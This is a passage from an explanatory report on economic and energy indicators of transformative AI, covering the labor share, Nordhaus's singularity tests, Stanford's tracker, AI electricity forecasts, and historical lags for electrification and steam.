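| 10 | 94% | 65% | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 69% | 60% | 37% | 13% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 77% | 60% | 19% | 1.5% |

As machines multiply, the labor share tends to zero if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above one, and rises toward 100% if it is below one. The elasticity determines how much the cost of using a machine falls, relative to the wage, as machines become more plentiful. Suppose the number of machines per worker grows tenfold. With an elasticity of 2, the relative cost of using a machine falls by a factor of about 3.2, but owners have ten times as many machines, so their income still rises about 3.2-fold relative to that of workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, the relative cost falls by a factor of 100, and the owners' relative income drops to a tenth of what it was.

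Autor and Kausik estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the United States was 0.92 between 1954 and 2019. Earlier estimates range from 0.5 to 1.5. If 0.92 is right, adding machines alone should have raised the labor share slightly, but the share fell, so something else must have pushed it down.

Automation may have raised *a*, which Autor and Kausik interpret as the share of tasks that machines perform. If *a* rises from 40% to 50% while *k* stays at 1, the labor share falls from 60% to 50% whatever the elasticity is. AI could also raise the elasticity. If it could do everything a worker does, machines and workers would be perfect substitutes, with an infinite elasticity.

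### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus turned this theory into a set of tests. He uses "singularity" for a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. The tests ask whether the economy is approaching that boundary:

| Test | What should happen near a singularity |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Capital can replace labor easily, with an elasticity above one |
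| Productivity | Productivity grows faster and faster |
| Capital share | Owners of capital receive a rising share of income |
| Capital-to-output ratio | The stock of capital grows faster than output, and the gap widens at an increasing rate |
| Information capital | Computers, software and similar assets make up a rising share of capital |
| Unmeasured productivity | A growing amount of productivity growth escapes the official accounts |

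An economic singularity depends on whether information can substitute for conventional inputs. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, called this the key question and concluded from his tests that the singularity "is not near". He repeated this conclusion when a journal published the paper in 2021.

Both verdicts came before ChatGPT, and the tests would have had trouble anticipating a sudden change. An elasticity estimated from past data reflects capital such as lathes and spreadsheets, but an AI system that can do a whole job is a different kind of capital.

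Suppose workers and AI systems that do the same jobs together receive 60% of all income. At first AI does only 0.1% as much work as people, but this amount doubles every year. Human workers' share of income starts at 59.9% and is still 58.1% after five years. It then falls to 30% by year ten and 12% by year twelve. An economist looking at the first five years would see a decline of less than two points, which could easily be ordinary variation. Data on AI itself would show the doubling long before national income data did.

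### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which Trammell helped develop, is a regularly updated version of Nordhaus's approach. The lab kept the tests on productivity, the capital share and information capital. It dropped the other three because it found no timely, consistent estimates of substitution and no regular source for unmeasured productivity, though it plans to add one.

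The lab dropped the capital-to-output ratio because it could move in either direction. Companies may build many data centers before AI raises output much, which would push the ratio up. But if machines later do all the work, the ratio will halve whenever better technology doubles each machine's output.

The lab then added more measures, for a total of twelve. One is the real interest rate, which could rise before growth does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so it takes higher interest rates to persuade them to save.

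Another addition is to trace the spending on a product through its whole supply chain. Suppose a company sells a laptop for $1,000, pays $100 in wages, keeps $100 as a return on its capital, and spends $800 on parts. If the parts makers pay half of the $800 to workers and half to owners of capital, capital's share of the laptop is ($100 + $400) / $1,000 = 50%. A share of 100% would mean that machines made the product and everything that goes into it without human labor. For electronics, this would be close to the case in growth models where machines build machines.

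To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend line to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far the data normally stray from the line. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019 on the assumption that the trend went flat in 2010 and only the ordinary fluctuations continued. The grade depends on where the average of the latest year's data falls among the simulated values. These were the grades on July 1, 2026:

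| Grade | Position among the simulated values | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 20th percentile or lower | None |
| Neutral | Between the 20th and 80th percentiles | Growth of output, of output per hour, of total factor productivity (output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain) and of energy consumption; capital's supply-chain share in electronics, and in the industry where it is highest |
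| Mild | From the 80th to just below the 95th percentile | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth of electricity generation |
| Strong | 95th percentile or higher | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |

Overall, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". In an earlier version from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, called "Takeoff Tracker", the only different grade was for interest rates, which were neutral.

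If the indicators had stayed at their 2010 trend levels apart from ordinary fluctuations, about 20% of them, or 2.4 of the twelve, should reach "mild" or higher by chance, and just as many should be contradictory. Six reached "mild" or higher and none was contradictory, so the results lean toward transformation. However, three of the six measure computing equipment, software or research, so those three are not independent evidence.

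The strong grade for capital's share of income is also weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Suppose the share has risen by 0.3 points every year since 1997, and ordinary fluctuations rarely carry it more than 3 points above its trend. By 2026 it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level, which counts as strong evidence even though the pace never changed. The lab chose this rule deliberately because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence. Its note on the capital share describes a continuing "historical upward trend", not a new acceleration.

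The supply-chain measures show more directly whether machines are replacing workers throughout production, and they suggest that machines in 2026 were not close to building other machines without people. In electronics, capital's share was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century.

### Two record lows

The US labor share reached record lows in 2026 in two official series. One of them, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, divides the compensation of workers in nonfarm businesses by the value of those businesses' output. In September, the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put this share at 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

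Another measure, based on Commerce Department figures, divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total of all incomes from production in the country. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits were a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

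The two percentages differ mainly because they count different workers and different parts of the economy. The Bureau includes the labor of self-employed people, who have no hourly wage, by assuming that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. The measure based on domestic income counts only employees. It also covers the whole economy, whereas the Bureau's measure covers only nonfarm businesses, which account for about 76% of GDP. The Bureau leaves out government and nonprofits, where most of the income is pay, and owner-occupied housing, which generates almost no pay.

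A simplified economy with $100 of output shows how these differences combine to change the measured labor share without changing anyone's pay. Nonfarm businesses produce $76 and spend $40 on labor, including $4 that statisticians assign to the self-employed. The labor share by the Bureau's method is 40/76, or 52.6%. The rest of the economy produces $24, including the rental value of people's homes, and pays its employees $13.50. Without the $4 assigned to the self-employed, employees in the whole economy receive $36 + $13.50 = $49.50, or 49.5% of income.

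The Bureau also keeps revising its own figures:

| Quarter of 2026 | First release | Second release | After the annual revision in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.1% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second | 52.9% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Third | 53.0% (the November release) | Due December 8 | n/a |

The revised percentages for the first two quarters follow from the index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, which gives each quarter's share relative to 2017. In November, the Bureau called the third quarter's 53.0% the lowest level on record. It had published a lower figure for the second quarter two months earlier, but the annual revision had since raised it. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, cited the old figure of 52.8% in a speech published a week after the revision.

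### A decline older than modern AI

More than half of the fall in the labor share since 2000 had happened by about 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT was released. According to Barr, the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010.

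Economists have several explanations for the long decline, and Autor and Kausik list five groups of them:

- Technology has taken over tasks that people used to do.
- Globalization has moved well-paid factory work abroad.
- Markets have become more concentrated, so that a few very profitable firms, which spend little of their revenue on pay, account for more of the economy.
- Unions have lost bargaining power.
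- The age and makeup of the workforce have changed.

These causes can act together, and some can make AI's effect look larger than it is. For example, if a chip company with few rivals doubles its prices, its higher profits raise the capital share even though machines have not replaced any workers.

Recent figures give some idea of why the labor share fell in 2026. The labor share equals hourly pay divided by the product of output per hour and the price of that output. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.5%, output per hour rose 2.1% and the labor share fell 1.6%. These figures imply that the price of business output rose about 4.1%. Hourly pay would have had to rise about 6.3% to keep up with prices and productivity.

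Productivity grew at almost exactly its long-run average of 2.2%, and hours worked rose slightly. Unusually, pay barely outpaced the prices of what businesses sold. If AI were rapidly replacing workers, we would expect faster productivity growth or fewer hours of work. It looks more like companies raised prices faster than their labor costs per unit of output rose, though the fear of automation might also have weakened workers' position in pay negotiations.

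The pace of the decline is no more reliable as a guide to AI than its cause. Suppose a forecaster decides to call AI transformative once the Bureau's labor share falls to 20%, and draws a straight line to that level:

| Period used for the pace | Fall per year | Share reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 to third quarter of 2026 | 0.41 points | About 2107 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 0.86 points | About 2065 |
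| First to second quarter of 2026, revised figures | 2.6 points | About 2039 |
| First to second quarter of 2026, September's figures | 3.6 points | About 2035 |

The average since 2000 and September's figures for early 2026 give dates 72 years apart. The annual revision changed the two quarters' shares by only 0.3 and 0.6 points, yet it moves the date by about four years. A single quarter is very weak evidence of a trend, so the early dates deserve little weight. But the long-run average may be just as misleading. In the example of AI workers whose output doubles each year, the human share barely moves for five years, then falls from 58% to 12% over the next seven.

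### Lower share, higher wages

Autor and Kausik show that wages can rise even when the labor share falls. A worker's hourly wage is the labor share multiplied by output per hour. If output is $100 an hour and workers receive 60%, the wage is $60. If automation cuts their share to 50% but raises output to $130 an hour, the wage rises to $65. With that cut in share, the wage rises as long as output per hour grows by more than 20%.

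Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker, *k*. In the simplest case, where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, the wage is proportional to *s* × *k*^(1 − *s*), where *s* is the labor share, and it peaks when *s* = 1/ln *k*. If *k* is 20, the wage is about 2.0 at a labor share of 60%, about 2.5 at 33% and about 1.5 at 10%. Automation therefore raises output enough to make up for labor's smaller share until the share reaches the wage-maximizing level, after which further automation lowers wages.

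One study estimates that the labor share was above the level that would maximize wages in all twelve industrialized countries it covered. In the United States, it attributes about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which held wage growth back by about 6%.

These estimates depend partly on the units used to measure capital. In the simple case above, counting the same machines in units half as large raises *k* from 20 to 40 and lowers the best labor share from 33% to 27%, although nothing in the economy has changed. The estimates for the twelve countries also use the logarithm of *k*, so their exact size should be treated with some caution.

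The result also applies only when innovation or investment causes the decline. If firms reduce the labor share by using market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall, because output does not rise to offset the smaller share. Their US estimate implies that a 1% fall in the labor share raises wages by about 2.4%. The 1.6% fall in the year to the third quarter of 2026 should have added nearly 4% to real pay, but real hourly pay rose only 1.0%. One year is too short to test a relationship estimated over 65 years, but the shortfall fits the view that prices and profit margins caused much of the recent decline.

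The political problem would remain even if average wages rose, because some workers could still lose and most people own little capital. Autor and Kausik compare the danger to the one facing countries rich in oil or minerals, where labor typically receives a small share of income and a small elite often holds power. Norway avoided this outcome by investing its oil revenue in a public fund.

### Naming the series and the release

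A forecast about "workers' share of income" is therefore hard to settle, even though agencies publish the share every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received less than half of US income by the measure based on domestic income, but not by the Bureau's. News reports add to the confusion by describing the Bureau's figure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, as a share of national income (EconoTimes) or of GDP (Crosby).

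As with GDP, a question also has to name a release, because the second quarter's share was below 53% in August and September but above it in November. A clearer question might read:

> Will the labor share of the US nonfarm business sector be below 45% in the fourth quarter of 2030? The first Bureau of Labor Statistics *Productivity and Costs* release to report that quarter will determine the answer, regardless of later revisions.

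Using the first release settles the question within months, but waiting for an annual revision gives a better estimate based on more complete data. A question about a "record low" also needs a rule for whether earlier quarters count as the Bureau first reported them or as it reports them now. The third quarter of 2026 set a record by the Bureau's current figures, but not compared with first releases, because in August the Bureau had reported 52.9% for the second quarter.

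## Energy use, of a whole society and of AI

Output and the labor share are calculated from sums of money, so they depend on prices. Energy is a physical quantity, and a kilowatt-hour is the same amount in any year. Forecasters use energy to measure two different things. A society's energy capture, which is all the energy its people take from their surroundings, gives a rough idea of what they are able to do. The electricity that AI consumes is an input, so it shows how much people are putting into AI but not what they get out of it.

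### Sixteen thousand years in kilocalories

In *Social Development*, the historian Ian Morris (2010) built an index to compare Eastern and Western societies since the last Ice Age. It has four parts: energy capture, organization (measured by the size of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. The society that scored highest on each part in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and every other society gets points in proportion.

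Energy capture covers food, animal feed, fuel of every kind and raw materials. Morris counts it in kilocalories per person per day, the unit that food labels call calories. An adult needs about 2,000 a day as food. His Western series follows whichever region was most developed at the time, from southwest Asia to Roman Italy and eventually the United States:

| Date | Kilocalories per person per day | Average growth per year since the row above |
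|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 | n/a |
| 10,000 BCE | 5,000 | 0.006% |
| 5000 BCE | 8,000 | 0.009% |
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 0.03% |
| 700 | 25,000 | −0.03% |
| 1700 | 32,000 | 0.02% |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 0.17% |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 0.89% |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 0.92% |

Reliable Western statistics on energy use go back only to the early 19th century, and even they tend to leave out the wood and straw that peasants burned. For earlier dates, Morris starts from rough figures that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971 for typical hunters, farmers and industrial societies, and adjusts them to fit local evidence.

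Estimates for ancient Rome depend heavily on judgment. Historians have estimated the empire's output per person by starting with the food people needed and adding up to 75% for everything else. In energy terms, their estimates range from about 4,400 to 12,700 kilocalories per person a day. Morris thinks these are far too low for Italy, because archaeologists have found large houses, mass-produced pottery and a single dump in Rome with the remains of 25 million shipping jars. He suspects the addition should be about 400%, which gives his figure of 31,000 kilocalories a day. That figure implies about 6,200 kilocalories of food and feed, so an addition of 75% would give only about 10,900.

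An error of this size would change how Rome compares with Europe in 1700, but it would not remove the jump after 1800. Even Morris's high figure for Rome is less than a seventh of the American figure for 2000.

The series can also be used to quantify "comparable to the industrial revolution", but the result depends on the baseline. Energy capture grew about 37 times as fast in the 20th century as it had on average in the thousand years before 1700. Another acceleration by that factor would bring growth of about 34% a year. Measured from the 18th century instead, the acceleration was only about fivefold, and a repeat would bring growth of 5% a year.

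### Other long series, and the revolution they miss

Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), which he describes as a personal project that grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy, compares six measures of human well-being and power: life expectancy, GDP per person, extreme poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. He chose measures with tolerable estimates of the world average going back thousands of years. On these measures, life was bad by modern standards until the industrial revolution, and most of them then improved enormously within a century or two.

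Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted world output and war-making capacity from 2000 BCE onward and found a similar break. Both lines turn sharply upward at the industrial revolution, even on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate is a straight line. This makes it less likely that the break comes from one badly chosen measure. But the evidence overlaps, because war-making capacity is also part of Morris's index.

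The agricultural revolution hardly shows up in energy per person. In Morris's series, energy capture per person rose by only 60% between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, while people in southwest Asia took up farming. Farming mainly allowed many more people to live, so it raised humanity's total energy capture much more. A forecaster who used energy per person as the test of transformative AI would therefore be relying on a measure that barely registers one of Karnofsky's two historical examples.

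### How long energy use could grow by 30% a year

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, and sunlight strikes the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would match all of that sunlight after

ln(174,000 / 20) / ln(1.3) = 9.07 / 0.262 ≈ 35 years.

Heat would become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If people used about 1,200 terawatts, this heat would warm the planet roughly as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Solar power would add less heat, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but fission or fusion plants would add all of theirs.

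| Growth in energy use per year | Years until 1,200 terawatts | Years until all the sunlight striking the Earth | Years until the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 139 | 307 | 1,034 |
| 10% | 43 | 95 | 321 |
| 30% | 16 | 35 | 117 |

The last two columns correspond to levels on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilizations by their energy use. In the version most people use today, a Type I civilization uses as much energy as its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilization uses the star's whole output, and a Type III civilization uses the output of a galaxy. These steps are too large for most forecasts about AI, because energy use could grow a thousandfold and transform life on Earth many times over while humanity remained well short of Type I.

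The calculation shows that explosive growth in energy use on Earth would have to be brief, but does not rule it out, since 16 years of growth at 30% a year would multiply energy use by 67. The same limit does not apply to output, which can grow faster than energy use if people learn to produce more with each kilowatt-hour.

### More output from the same energy

Rich countries have grown their economies for decades without using more energy per person. Americans use roughly a fifth less energy per person than in 1973, though real output per person has more than doubled. Engines and buildings waste less energy, services make up more of the economy, and factories abroad now make many of the goods that Americans buy. Someone who looked only at energy use per person would have concluded that little had changed since 1973, despite the arrival of the personal computer and the internet.

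Morris gives a similar reason for not relying on energy capture alone. By his estimates, energy capture per person roughly doubled in the 20th century, while city size grew fourfold, war-making capacity fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold. AI seems most likely to directly change war-making capacity and information technology, the two parts of the index that grew most.

The full index would register such changes, but it is much less precise than a physical unit. Morris says that assigning war-making scores is subjective. He gives China's Han dynasty 0.08 points at its height and says that 0.1 would also be defensible. Because he scales every part of the index to the year 2000, the parts that grew fastest in modern times count for almost nothing in earlier periods. Rome gets about 34 points for energy but only 0.12 for war-making, even though its armies conquered the Mediterranean.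 Weighting the parts equally is also a judgment, which Morris defends by saying that nobody has a good reason to prefer other weights.

### AI's share of US electricity

Statistics on AI's electricity use are much newer. In its second survey, LEAP asked what percentage of US electricity would go to training and running AI systems. Murphy and colleagues put the share at about 1% in 2024. The median expert forecast 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040.

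The institute will settle the question using credible reports from bodies such as the US Energy Information Administration or the International Energy Agency, or peer-reviewed research. If it finds none, it will consult at least three experts in estimating AI's energy use. The question covers the electricity used by AI-specialized servers, whatever they are doing. This includes an AI server running a weather simulation but excludes a phone running a small AI model.

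The newest official estimates come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with support from the Department of Energy. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that all US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. They expect 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

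AI servers would account for 55% of the 2030 total, or about 6.5% of US electricity, slightly below the panel's 7%. This figure leaves out cooling and losses in power equipment, which add about 14% in buildings designed for AI. Including them raises AI's share to 7.4%. If these estimates proved exactly right, a forecast of "more than 7%" would be correct only if the institute counts this overhead.

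Other recent forecasts for data centers are as high or higher. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from a research institute that serves the electricity industry, projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports a 20% forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF, which had raised its estimate of data centers' 2035 power needs by 83% in about seven months. If AI servers still account for 55% of data center use in 2035, AI would use about 11% of US electricity under that forecast, close to what LEAP's panel expected for 2040.

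However, credible projections can differ widely. The IEA projected in 2025 that US data centers would use about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030, a third less than the Berkeley estimate, although the two used broadly similar methods. CleanTechnica's *Data Center Server Energy Use Grows Across The Commercial Building Stock* (2026) reports an EIA projection that servers will use between 446 and 818 terawatt-hours in 2050. The Berkeley figures imply that servers will use about 425 terawatt-hours by 2030, just below the low end of the EIA's range for 2050.

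### Why nobody can read AI's use off a meter

These are forecasts, and estimates made after 2030 should be closer together. They will still be estimates, because an electricity meter records what a whole building uses, and many buildings contain both AI servers and ordinary ones. The EIA's regular figures are even less detailed. They group data centers with shops and offices in the commercial sector, as Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) notes.

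Smith and colleagues therefore work from the equipment up. They estimate how many servers companies have bought, how many are still running and how much power each one draws on average, and then add storage, networks and cooling. Every step involves some guesswork:

- **Purchases.** Market analysts often infer the number of chips from sales revenue and typical prices. Companies such as Google also design chips for their own use and rarely say how many they install. For lack of better data, the Berkeley team assumes that all of these custom chips are in the United States.
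- **Lifetime.** The main estimate assumes that AI servers last five years. With four years, total data center use in 2030 is 9% lower.
- **Workload.** Servers that answer users' requests have to be ready for the busiest hour, so the team assumes that they use only about 20% of their computing capacity on average by 2030. It also assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power. If both figures are 30%, data centers use about 21% more electricity in 2030 with exactly the same machines.

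Workload strongly affects a server's average power use. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts when busy. If it is busy 20% of the time and draws 2 kilowatts when idle, it averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 kilowatts. If it is busy 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts when idle, it averages 5.1 kilowatts, or 42% more. The increase for all data centers is smaller because they also run other equipment.

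Even estimates for past years change. Berkeley Lab reported in 2024 that data centers had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, but the new report's growth figures imply about 168 for that year. A question about all data centers would be easier to settle than LEAP's because no one would have to separate AI servers from the rest. However, the answer would also depend on other uses, such as video streaming.

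### Electricity without transformation, and the reverse

Even a perfect measure of AI's share of electricity use could stay flat while AI became much more capable. If engineers doubled the useful work AI does per kilowatt-hour every year, after five years AI would do 32 times as much work with the same amount of electricity. Data centers followed a similar pattern between 2010 and 2018, when the amount of computing they did worldwide grew more than sixfold while their electricity use rose by only about 6%.

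Smith and colleagues find that each generation of chips does more computing per unit of energy, but that companies are currently adding computing faster than efficiency is improving. EPRI also doubts that efficiency will fully offset growth in demand in the near term. Because chips are becoming more efficient, the electricity figures understate how fast AI computing is growing, by an amount that changes from year to year.

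A high share could also come from a failed investment boom. In the server example, an idle server draws 2 kilowatts, more than half of the 3.6 it averages in ordinary use. If companies built far more data centers than their customers needed and left the servers switched on, AI's measured share would rise with little benefit to anyone.

Data centers' share of electricity also depends on how much the rest of the economy uses. Smith and colleagues use a grid forecast in which other electricity use grows by 24% between 2024 and 2030. Without that growth, the same data centers would account for about 14% of US electricity in 2030, instead of 11.8%. The share varies even more by location. According to EPRI, data centers already use over 25% of Virginia's electricity, about five times the national share. Virginia's share is higher because more data centers are located there, not because AI has changed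 life there five times as much.

### What a physical unit is good for

The best reason to keep measuring energy use is that it avoids real GDP's price-index problem. Producing a cheap AI translation takes the same amount of electricity no matter how statisticians value it.

Large-scale energy use is also hard to fake. Power stations need fuel deliveries, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment on a data center's roof. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because its GDP figures were unreliable. Outsiders could similarly check a company's statements about AI against its energy use, though this is harder if its data centers generate their own power off the grid.

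Recorded energy use also depends on how statisticians count solar power. A coal plant burns about three kilowatt-hours' worth of coal for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a country replaces the plant with solar panels that supply the same amount of electricity, the energy recorded for that supply falls by two-thirds when statisticians count the coal but only the panels' electricity. Some agencies avoid this by counting solar power as the fuel that a conventional plant would have burned. A forecast of a country's total energy use has to specify the method, especially if AI companies are about to build many solar panels.

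## Electricity and printing measured in hindsight

Electricity and printing are old enough that we can check what each measure would have shown over the years. A forecaster would want to know whether the technology's effects appeared in a measure at all and, if so, how long after its invention.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year. A year after that, electric motors began to drive factory machines. But according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900.

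The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a short article of 1990, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which the essay *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* revisits. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the later stages:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Years since Edison began selling electricity |
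|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 7 |
| 1900 | Less than 5% | 18 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 37 |
| 1929 | 78% | 47 |

In 1889, electric motors had a capacity of some 15,000 horsepower, out of a total of about 5.8 million. More than a quarter of that electric capacity was in printing and publishing, where cleanliness and a steady speed mattered.

In a typical factory of the time, one steam engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and when the engine broke down, production could stop throughout the factory.

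The first factory owners to use electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Later, owners divided their machines into groups, each with a motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so factories could be light, single-story buildings with machines arranged in the order that materials passed through them. Workers could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

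Few owners would scrap a working steam-powered factory to get these benefits. For large plants, steam was also cheaper than electricity in the early years. David and Wright find that electricity prices fell substantially only after 1914–1917, as large regional power stations took over from generators in individual factories. In the 1920s, investment conditions were good, and firms designed new plants around electric motors.

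### The surge and where it shows

We can compare several measures over four decades using Devine's figures. The factory columns begin in 1889, a year before the national ones.

| Decade | Factory output per hour of work | Factory output per unit of capital | National output | National energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890s | +15% | −10% | +46% | +68% |
| 1900s | +14% | −15% | +60% | +95% |
| 1910s | +12% | −18% | +15% | +34% |
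| 1920s | +72% | +52% | +33% | +13% |

Factory productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison first sold electricity. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

National output had no such surge. It grew more slowly in the 1920s than in the 1890s or 1900s, partly because the Great Depression had begun by 1930. Over longer periods, growth averaged 3.3% a year from 1890 to 1920 and 3.1% from 1920 to 1950. Output per person grew slightly faster in the later period because the population grew more slowly, but neither growth rate came close to the thresholds that forecasters now use for transformative AI. Factories were only part of the economy. Total factor productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing during the 1920s but by only 22% in the private economy as a whole.

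Growth in total energy use would have been a misleading measure of how transformative electricity was. Energy use nearly doubled in the 1900s, when steam still drove most machines, but grew slowly in the 1920s, when motors took over. The effect of electricity is clearer in the energy used per dollar of output, which peaked around 1920 and fell by 18% in the next five years. Electricity helped people get more from each ton of coal because large power stations burned fuel efficiently and factories no longer had to turn idle shafts.

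The labor share would have been no clearer a measure of electricity's effect. Real hourly pay for industrial workers was 50–70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, mainly because the First World War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe. Since pay jumped before factory productivity did, workers' share of factory income probably rose and then fell, at least as much because of the change in immigration as because of electric motors.

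The drop in immigration also makes it harder to tell how much of the productivity surge came from electrification. David and Wright argue that electrification and higher wages worked together, because firms that had to pay more chose workers more carefully and organized their work better. David's 1990 article linked about half of the acceleration in factory productivity to the growth of electric motor capacity, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to the article. This is a statistical association, so it doesn't show how much productivity would have risen if immigration had continued.

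Nobody in 1930 could have drawn up the table above. The US government received its first official estimates of national income in 1934, and the economist John Kendrick published the productivity figures in 1961, 79 years after Edison began selling electricity. A forecaster at the time would have had to ask engineers, who had noticed electricity early but misjudged its main use. In an 1891 lecture, Louis Bell called electricity an "enormously powerful and convenient means of transferring power". He meant carrying power to the factory from a distant river or coal depot. A panel of engineers that year might have ranked electricity high, but few would have done so because of factory design.

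### Computers everywhere except in the statistics

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which became known as the Solow paradox. David wrote about electric motors to explain this paradox. He argued that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about motors, and would have been wrong to dismiss them.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later gave an accounting explanation in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make $10 million worth of goods a year. For three years, ten of them stop making goods to plan a new layout and train their colleagues. Output falls to $9 million a year, so measured productivity drops by 10%. But those ten workers are producing knowledge of how to run the new factory, which costs about $1 million a year in lost output and which statisticians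 mostly leave out. In the fourth year, all 100 return to production and make $12 million worth of goods. Measured productivity is 20% higher than at the start, partly as a return on the $3 million of largely unrecorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J.

Statistics therefore understate productivity while firms are reorganizing and overstate its growth afterwards. Output per unit of capital in American factories roughly followed this path, falling by 37% between 1889 and 1919 and then rising by half over the next ten years. However, it had already fallen by more than a fifth between 1879 and 1889, when factories had hardly any electric motors, so electrification cannot explain the whole decline.

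The economic historian Nicholas Crafts resolves the paradox differently in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, which compares steam in Britain with electricity and with computers and communications technology in the United States. He finds that computers were already contributing a lot to growth before 1995 by historical standards, so the puzzle, in his view, is why economists had expected more so soon.

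If hidden investment is holding down the figures, slow growth today could come before a surge. But if people expect too much, growth may stay modest even after firms finish reorganizing.

### Steam, a century after Watt

Steam took even longer to affect growth. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, finds that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its largest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Steam reached its potential only with high-pressure engines after 1850.

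Crafts uses growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. A technology contributes in two ways:

contribution to growth = (income share of the new equipment × growth in that equipment per worker) + (output share of the industries that improve × their productivity growth)

Both parts depend on shares, which are small when a technology is new. If income from steam engines is 1% of national income and the number of engines per worker grows by 4% a year, the equipment adds 0.04 percentage points to growth. If the income share is 3%, the same 4% increase adds 0.12 points. A technology can therefore improve rapidly for decades before its effect is visible in national figures.

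The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a summary of Crafts's later research, attributes the shares' slow growth to gradual improvements in the technology, slow declines in quality-adjusted equipment prices, and the time firms need to reorganize.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI uses the industrial revolution as its standard, but that revolution would have been hard to recognize at the time from either productivity growth or workers' share of income. British productivity growth rose only gradually, to about 0.6–0.8% a year between 1830 and 1860. Workers' share of income changed little between 1770 and 1860, while profits rose mostly at the expense of land rents. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, attributes the revolution's importance to a "new method of invention", which raised the pace of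 technological progress over the long run.

### Cities with presses and cities without

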